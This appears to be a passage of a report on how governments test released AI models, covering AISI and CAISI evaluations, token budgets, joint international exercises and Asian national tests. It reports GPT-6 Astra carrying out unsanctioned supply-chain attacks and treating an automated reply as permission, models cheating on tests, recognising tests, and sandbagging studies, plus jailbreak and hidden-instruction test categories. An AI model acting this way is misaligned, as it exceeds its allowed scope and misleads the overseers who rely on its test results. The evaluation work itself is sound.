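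AISI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, this time with every action simulated. It ran the test before the model's release and published the results afterwards, on 28 September, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI instructed the model only to complete a hacking evaluation, and tested whether it would also attack outside software projects that weren't part of the task.

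In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra often requested permission first, but received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting that no human had written it.

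Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall this large, so unclear limits seem to have caused much of the behaviour. The four remaining attacks still broke an explicit limit, though in scenarios chosen because they were likely to trigger attacks.

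OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable result, with Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can behave better on average and worse in one difficult situation, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

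AISI's rates therefore help show what Astra may attempt when its limits are vague and the filters are missing or fail, but they don't predict how often a customer will see such an attack. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, which AISI considered the test's main limitation.

### What can a finding still change after release?

A finding can still lead a developer to fix a closed-weight model. In December 2025, the UK government described AISI's work with companies on such fixes but named no product that had changed as a result. AISI links the improvement in some safeguards to extra layers of protection that several companies added. Without the names of Models A and B, outsiders can't tell whether a government test contributed to the difference between them.

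Customers can also act on a finding. The Astra result is a reason to give an agent a precise list of what it may access. Because the model sometimes ignored such a list, a company should also withhold any password or network access that the agent doesn't need.

Saved copies of an open-weight model stay as they are, but a test finding can affect later versions and how businesses use the current one. Z.ai could train its next model to refuse more biology questions, and a business that offers GLM-5.2 to customers could add a biology filter to its service.

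## How far can a test fall short of what a model can do?

A test can badly underestimate a model if it stops too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that when the limit on hacking tasks was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best models could reliably finish tasks that take a skilled human about 14 hours, up from about 2. Poor prompts, scaffolds or installations can also lower a score. Models sometimes look up the answers or cheat, which raises it. CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 shows how several of these choices affect a comparison between American and Chinese models.

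### What each level of access allows

| Access | What testers can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Test the product that customers use, including its filters | Switch off the filters, or stop the developer changing the model |
| Version arranged with the developer | Test without filters, sometimes before release | Usually, retrain the model or examine its internal activity |
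| Downloaded weights | Choose the settings, keep one version, examine the model's internal activity and retrain it | Reproduce every part of the developer's own service |

The version of a model that testers get by arrangement may differ from the one that customers get. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who cites AISI's results for Mythos Preview therefore needs to know which version those results are for.

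### Did CAISI's set-up favour the American models?

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their developers' usual filters. The filters would probably have blocked some hacking tasks and lowered the scores, so removing them gives a better measure of ability. But it also makes the American lead in hacking look larger than it is in the products people can actually use, because GPT-5.5 customers have to get past the filters and people who download GLM-5.2 don't. Removing the filters matters much less for a maths contest, where they have little to block.

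CAISI turned the American models' filters back on for its safeguards tests. GPT-5.5's hacking scores and refusals therefore come from different set-ups, and no ordinary customer gets both the full hacking ability and the weaker protection.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's service. This kept the model version constant and CAISI's private tasks hidden from the developer, but a faulty installation could have lowered the scores. If Z.ai filters requests to its service, GLM-5.2 could also seem more willing to answer harmful questions in CAISI's tests than it is for Z.ai's customers. CAISI warns that testing through services like Z.ai's might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

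Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a hosted model can have a filter that its published weights lack. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, with the same model running unfiltered on another company's servers. The audit also left the model's reasoning on in the first case and off in the second, so any difference between the two can't be attributed to the filter alone.

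### Prompts, compression and scaffolds

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability. Testers may improve the prompt, add tools, build a better scaffold or let several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times the computing power.

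CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on maths using a prompt from Z.ai, a few lines long, that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on the three maths contests, slightly more than Opus 4.8's 96.7%. A drop of 5 to 10% would have left it at about 88% to 92%, clearly behind Opus 4.8.

The prompt contains no mathematical help, so it may simply have made the final answer easier for the grader to find. CAISI was right to use it, since the test was meant to measure mathematics, not formatting. But other models may have equally useful prompts that CAISI didn't try.

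CAISI also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores parameters in 8 bits instead of 16. This roughly halves the memory needed but makes the parameters less precise, which can lower scores. CAISI chose this version because Z.ai seemed to be serving it to its own users. The compressed version's scores matched Z.ai's on a science test and a maths contest, so a large loss on short questions is unlikely. But neither test involves hundreds of steps, so the comparison could have missed a small loss on long agent tasks.

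All the models used the same general-purpose scaffold on most agent tasks. This makes the comparison consistent, but it may lower the score of a model whose developer trained it to use different tools. The scaffold may also be one reason CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'.

Testers must also decide how to divide computing power between attempts. They can give a model one long attempt, in which it can notice and correct mistakes, or several short ones, any of which might succeed. McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the computer system changes as the model works in it. A test that allows only short attempts may therefore underestimate a model's ability to attack a network.

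### How much do larger token budgets reveal?

AISI published its first results on this in March 2026. Working with the security firm Irregular, it found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

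Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 35% would take about 100 million tokens. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Further gains become expensive, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could still afford them.

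McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to seven benchmarks and as many as 12 models. This table compares the usual budgets on five of the benchmarks with the larger ones they tried. The gains are averages for six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
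| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Testers already use large computing budgets for the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there don't mean that computing power is unimportant. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others, since it covers only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens hardly help. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

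Some of these gains also depend on feedback that a user might not have. In half of the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for many cyberattacks, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but much less so for someone asking a medical question.

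#### Longer tasks and newer models

A fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks. AISI found that tasks taking a person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so tests with a small budget can understate progress. AISI had estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the length of hacking task models could reliably finish was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the growth was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

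AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed-weight models used 2.5 million tokens per skill task, a small budget that could have distorted the results. AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed-weight models. This is good evidence that the budget didn't cause the open-weight models' lag on those tasks.

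AISI said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it hadn't tried to optimise its set-up for them. The true lag may therefore be a little shorter than its estimate of four to seven months.

#### Why two budgets can be hard to compare

CAISI's limit for its hacking puzzles was 1 million "weighted" tokens, which isn't directly comparable to AISI's 50 million because of how CAISI weights them. It counts each output token as 1 and each new input token as 0.23, then adds 0.02 for every input token, including text that the agent sends again.

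Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million tokens of new text, and resending that text brings its total input to 20 million (all invented figures). CAISI would count 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 830,000 weighted tokens. A simple count of all input and output would be 20.2 million. CAISI's budget is therefore larger than it looks, though readers can't convert it exactly to a simple count without knowing how the agent used its tokens.

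### What could an attacker gain by retraining a model?

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place, so its results leave out what an attacker could gain by retraining the weights.

Retraining can remove a model's refusals and teach it new skills. Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would probably have had little effect on its ExploitBench score, because it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's safeguards tests. Removing them could have made a larger difference on the biology questions. Extra training on examples of hacking might also have raised the hacking scores, but CAISI's results can't show by how much.

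A retraining test can also exaggerate a model's ability if testers train the model on the questions they later use to score it, because the model may learn those questions without becoming more capable in general. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and scoring.

To fill this gap, CAISI could test one altered copy of each open-weight model and publish its score next to that of the original.

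### Leaked answers and cheating

A model can get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It may have seen the answers in training, or may find them during the test. New tasks prevent the first problem but not always the second. CAISI once left the answer to a hacking puzzle in a settings file, and models found it.

CAISI searched its old test records and found other successes that shouldn't have counted. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the program it was meant to repair, and o4-mini's changes passed the automatic check on five of the 498 tasks without properly fixing the bug. On CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect on a server without using the intended flaw.

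Five false passes would raise a score by only 1 percentage point on SWE-bench Verified, but by about 33 points on the 15 CVE-Bench tasks in CAISI's search. American models did all the successful cheating that CAISI describes. If any of those runs counted towards its 2025 comparison with DeepSeek, they would have made the American lead look slightly larger.

AISI looked for attempts to cheat as well as successes. In July 2026, it reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't cheat more often.

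AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected the results. These rates therefore don't mean that up to 14% of its published successes are false, though AISI can't rule out cheating that it failed to notice. Asking the models is not a reliable check either, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

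Testers can prevent some cheating by cutting off the internet, but this may make a test less realistic, because a real attacker can look up a manual or install software. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run entirely offline, while models in hacking tests can install software and visit a few approved websites.

Clear rules help too. On CVE-Bench, CAISI told models not to look up any extra information about a flaw, although it considered reading the target program's source code acceptable. A model that obeyed the written rule could have scored lower than one that ignored it. CAISI rewrote the rule and now uses other models to search the records for suspicious runs. These reviewing models work better when CAISI gives them the intended solution, because they can then spot an answer that the tested model reached another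 way.

### Can models recognise a test?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, studied this with fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

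A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* examined eight open-weight models on four benchmarks. It compared answers given after a model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test with answers given without such a remark. The differences were mostly small, but the study couldn't rule out that a model had recognised a test without writing this down.

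A model recognising that it is being tested is a more serious problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A hacking puzzle is obviously a puzzle, but a model will usually still try to solve it. A sabotage test is much less informative if the model knows that the company and staff in it are invented.

AISI has tried to make its sabotage tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues found that none of the models they tested could reliably tell the simulated sessions from real ones. However, AISI wrote in its summary of the study that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could distinguish tests from real use when asked. The two statements may refer to different comparisons, but together they don't justify confidence that a model will mistake a test for real use.

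Clues can also come from the computer system around a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite AISI's attempts to prevent this.

### Would testers notice deliberate underperformance?

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes an AISI study of whether testers could detect this. One AISI team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests while others served as decoys. A second AISI team tried ten ways of finding the underperformers.

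Reading the models' answers and test records didn't reveal underperformance, because the first team had trained its models to closely imitate weaker ones. Asking the models to admit to underperforming also failed. Measuring their internal activity worked better, but the first team later caused false alarms by giving the models odd habits, such as switching languages.

Training a model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance in every case. This technique removes underperformance better than it detects it, because it also improved models that weren't holding back. It is also hard to use on long, open-ended tasks, where testers may have no perfect example to show the model.

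There is little evidence that released models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI searched records of its past tests and found no sandbagging, though models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and sometimes partly refused tasks. This is weak reassurance, because reading records was one of the methods that failed in AISI's exercise. But the underperforming models in that exercise were artificial, and a model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might leave more traces in its reasoning.

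Testers can learn more from open-weight models than closed-weight ones about the gap between test results and what a model can do. CAISI could retrain its copy of GLM-5.2 or examine the model's internal activity without asking Z.ai, but it would need OpenAI's help to do the same with GPT-5.5.

### How soon does a result expire?

The result of a safeguards test on a hosted model can suddenly become outdated, because the developer can change a filter without changing the model's name. In 2024, AISI suggested testing a model again after a major update or when it gains a new tool, such as web search. It also recommended new tests when outsiders find better scaffolds or new ways past the safeguards.

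A downloaded copy of a model doesn't change, but a test result for it can still become outdated, especially if the model failed. A copy of Kimi K3 that has completed an attack will still be able to do so next year, but one that failed may succeed with a larger token budget or a better scaffold. The increase from 2-hour to 14-hour tasks came entirely from a larger budget. As tokens get cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford such budgets.

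A model's ranking can go out of date within weeks. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. Kimi K3 became available to users a month later and beat it on both hacking tests that NIST reported. Agarwal had audited Kimi K3's published weights by 10 August, so GLM-5.2's lead among open-weight models had lasted less than two months, although CAISI's scores for it were still valid.

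Frequent retesting would be easier if testers could predict the results of large evaluations from small ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation that uses up to 27 billion tokens, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per run. Twenty runs of up to 1 million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. But short runs poorly predict which new tasks a model will be able to solve, which is often what a government most wants to know.

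The table lists the main limits, the likely direction of each error and what testers can do about it:

| Limit | Likely error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters left on during a capability test | Score too low for ability, but realistic for customers | Test with and without filters |
| Poor prompt, scaffold or installation | Score too low | Use the developer's settings, reproduce a published score and try more than one scaffold |
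| Small token budget | Score too low, especially for long tasks and newer models | Publish scores at several budgets |
| No retraining of open weights | Misuse risk too low | Test an altered copy |
| Leaked answers | Score too high | Use private tasks and restrict internet access |
| Cheating | Score too high | Set clear rules, add hidden checks and review the records |
| Recognition of the test | Behaviour may look too good | Make tests more realistic and check whether models can identify them |
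| Deliberate underperformance | Score too low | Retrain on correct examples and examine internal activity |
| Old result | Ability probably too low; safeguards wrong in either direction | Publish the date and version, and retest after major changes |

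## What have other governments and joint exercises tested?

Between late 2024 and July 2025, an international network of institutes ran three joint exercises on released models, mainly to compare testing methods. In the first, institutes from three countries gave the same model scores up to nine points apart on one benchmark. In the later exercises, safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English, and automated graders frequently disagreed with people. Taiwan and South Korea have also examined Chinese AI on their own, but many of their findings are about how an app handles data rather than what its model does.

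The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they confirmed a narrower focus on how to measure AI and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

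### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose public benchmarks that were probably already too easy for leading models, because they wanted to compare procedures. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 asks questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

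| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% |

Singapore and the US used the same eight worked examples in their GSM8K prompts, but their first results differed by more than six points. The institutes shared their code and records and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its output. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so most of the mistakes in its first result came from the test rather than the model.

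The SQuAD2.0 gap came from deliberate choices. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The benchmark's F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model included:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

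If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "It was Marie Curie", its recall is 100% but its precision is 50%, so it scores 67% for a correct answer. Instructions to answer as briefly as possible could therefore raise the score without making the model better at reading.

The British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 were 9.4 points apart, although their margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Such margins cover chance variation within one set-up, but not the effect of choosing a different one. Comparing scores from different institutes' reports is therefore risky, even on the same benchmark. Comparisons within a single report are safer if the testers treated every model alike.

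### Do safeguards hold in ten languages?

The second exercise tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 (27B). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the tests in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, but some languages got only part of the set.

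People judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but never more than about 10 to 15% behind. The models did worst against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers to these were acceptable for at least one model. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

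Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which model got which scores. The gap between the models' scores was especially large in Kiswahili, at up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm.

The testers also had a third model grade the answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because of the practical detail.

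The disagreement is as large as the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. Some of the disagreements may cancel out, but an institute that relied only on the automated grader could still have ranked the languages in the wrong order.

People in different places can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for a Hong Kong audience but judged the answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid under Canadian law.

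The exercise also had a hacking part, with over 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks. It used only Mistral Large, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

### Agents and the risk of fraud

The network published its third joint testing exercise on 17 July 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the US took part, nine in total. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full account, doesn't name the models. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used a large closed-weight model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B) as agents.

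Each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This time the languages included Hindi but not Cantonese or Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file contained an attacker's hidden instructions, or in which a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. All the tools were simulated.

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B passed 23%. The best pass rate in this exercise, which tested agents, was 60 to 70%. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, some combinations of model and risk had a pass rate of about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

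The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but it had to handle a harmless one properly, and refusing counted as a failure. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. Model A's 46% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that it acted dangerously in the other 54% of cases.

A model can also look safer because it is less capable. On the tasks about sensitive information, Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers concluded that it was worse at following an attacker's hidden instructions when those instructions were in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, which is a good reason to test each new model rather than rely on its predecessor's result.

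Averaged over both agents, the pass rate was about 40% in English and 37% in Hindi. Each figure comes from 312 attempts, so chance could move it by about five points either way, and small differences between languages mean little.

Two other models graded the agents, and they disagreed with people more often than the grader in the second exercise had. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement of about 23% for one and 28% for the other. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People failed it for having started, but some automated graders passed it because it hadn't finished. The automated graders were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

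### Which settings changed the hacking scores?

AISI led the other half of the exercise, in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two more unnamed models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. They used the 40 puzzles in Cybench and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called InterCode. Each model tried every puzzle ten times, and the testers then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes made little difference to the scores. Adding instructions to reason step by step didn't help. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models usually found another way to run them, but token use on InterCode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a much lower token limit, losing that tool might have reduced the scores far more.

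Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating ideas that had already failed. AISI later found large gains from bigger budgets with newer models, so the 2025 result probably reflects how weak these two models were at long tasks.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was the setting that mattered most. Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. The summaries by Seah and colleagues and UK AISI swap the two models, but the detailed results and the statistical analysis both show that Model E was more sensitive to temperature.

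A single attempt at each puzzle would not have reliably shown which ones a model could solve. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same with 39. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five of the ten attempts.

Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle's instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the test computer couldn't reach a file on the internet, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. More capable models might have found a way around many of these faults, so fixing them could have changed the gap between the two models.

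### What the network now recommends

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, report their uncertainty and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The joint exercises don't fully meet that last standard, because outsiders can't repeat a test on a model identified only as "Model E".

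The first detailed guidance followed in July, in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Much of it addresses problems from the exercises:

- Testers should grade every model's answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to measure its best performance.
- They should check automated graders against people on a representative sample.
- They should compare early results with the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.
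- They should refine prompts on one set of questions and report results from another.

For the last of these, the guidance suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for refinement and 20 to 30% for the final score. Cybench is so small that this would leave only 8 to 12 puzzles to score, each worth at least 8 percentage points. But the guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more.

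The paper doesn't settle which of the three SQuAD2.0 scores was right, because the answer depends on the purpose of the test. The American score is a better estimate of what Llama could do with careful prompting, and the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get.

The guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their abilities. It leaves out safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. Much of what AISI and CAISI have published about released models, including their work on jailbreaks and cyber ranges, is therefore partly or wholly outside its scope. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

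Three members have also written about the open questions. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the whole product, because people use a model together with its filters and tools. France's institute advises testers with little money to work out which decision a test will inform, then start with a small test. Canada's institute wants testers to disclose as much as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as datasets about chemical weapons or details of jailbreaks. UK AISI's examples of such material do not include model names.

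### Taiwan tested both a model and five apps

Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security (NICS) tested a copy of DeepSeek that it had downloaded, so this was a test of the model itself. According to NICS's *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告*, it used 500 jailbreak prompts of its own. These are the shares of attacks that the model resisted:

| Type of attack | Resisted |
|---|---|
| Giving the model the start of a harmful text to continue | 20–32% |
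| Hiding the request in program code | 40–50% |
| Asking the model to play a role | 50–58% |
| Posing as an administrator or regulator | 50–82% |

The result supports CAISI's finding that simple jailbreaks often worked on DeepSeek's models. But NICS doesn't identify the version it tested, explain the ranges or give another model's scores for comparison. NICS considered the downloaded model riskier than the online service because DeepSeek seemed to supply no separate filter with the download, whereas Meta offers one called Llama Guard. A company can add such a filter itself, so the advice not to use DeepSeek for any purpose goes further than the test justifies.

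In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, published the results of an inspection of five Chinese apps. Part of the inspection checked the apps against 15 security indicators, such as whether they collected location data or screenshots. Tongyi violated 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight, according to the Taipei Times (2025). These counts apply only to the apps, so someone who downloads the weights of Alibaba's Qwen without installing its Tongyi app isn't exposed to the app's permissions.

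The other part used ten indicators to examine what the apps wrote. The bureau found that they called Taiwan "a province of China", avoided words such as "democracy" and could easily produce inflammatory or defamatory text. It also said that, under certain circumstances, they could carry out remote code execution, which means running commands on another computer. The press accounts give examples but no scores for this part, so readers can't tell from them which app was the most biased. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) calls the five both "apps" and "models", so readers could easily mistake the violation counts for a ranking of the models.

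Taiwan also has an AI Evaluation Center, which wrote the ten indicators. The digital minister told a conference covered by Taiwan News that the center had assessed 163 language models on their traditional Chinese, their understanding of Taiwanese society and their alignment with Taiwan's values. Unlike CAISI's narrative score, the last criterion measures how well a model fits the values of the tester's own country.

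### What South Korea checked

South Korea's National Intelligence Service reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek collected users' keyboard patterns, could send chat records to Chinese companies' servers and shared personal data with advertisers without limit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin*. These findings are about DeepSeek's online service, but Kim (2025), in *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks*, presented them as a warning against using the open-source model R1, which anyone can run without DeepSeek's servers.

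The agency also looked at DeepSeek's answers in Korean and Chinese. DeepSeek described kimchi as Korean when asked in Korean, but said it came from China when asked in Chinese, according to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese* (2025). When asked in Chinese about Dano, a festival also celebrated in Korea, DeepSeek described it as a traditional Chinese festival. These answers are consistent with the differences between languages that CAISI later measured using many more questions. A few examples can't show how often DeepSeek changes its answer, or whether the cause is the model or a filter in the service.

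GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reports that South Korea's privacy regulator objected to the app's unclear transfers of data to third parties and possibly excessive collection of personal information. DeepSeek could fix both problems by changing how the app handles data, but not by making the model safer.

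## How does China test models its own companies have released?

China checks its companies' AI mainly through registration, which a public chatbot must pass before launch. State-affiliated bodies also test models after release, mostly for illegal content, data leaks and false statements. One such body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), rated 11 of 15 models as medium or high risk on coding requests in July 2025. CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for more extreme dangers, such as loss of control, and reported in 2025 that no model had crossed its red lines.

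### Who does the testing?

China has no single counterpart to AISI or CAISI. Several bodies share the work:

| Body | Tie to the state | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs the AI Safety Benchmark |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Under the same ministry | Began building another benchmark in July 2026 |
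| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Tests for severe risks and develops its own models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of research institutions | Hosts discussions with foreign experts |
| Concordia AI | None; it calls itself an independent social enterprise | Writes guidance on managing risk |

CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory come closest to the Western institutes. Researchers have listed both among the most promising counterparts, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. The association's name sounds more official, but CAICT mentions it only as the host of a 2025 conference event, not as a tester.

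Concordia AI works closely with the organisations it advises, and wrote a risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory in 2025 and another with Z.ai in November 2026. Three Z.ai employees contributed to the second, Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework is therefore guidance written partly by a developer of open-weight models, not a government test of GLM-5.3.

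### Registration before launch

Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to complete a safety assessment and register the service, as CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) explains. A national standard supports this process, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups:

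- content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism or pornography
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

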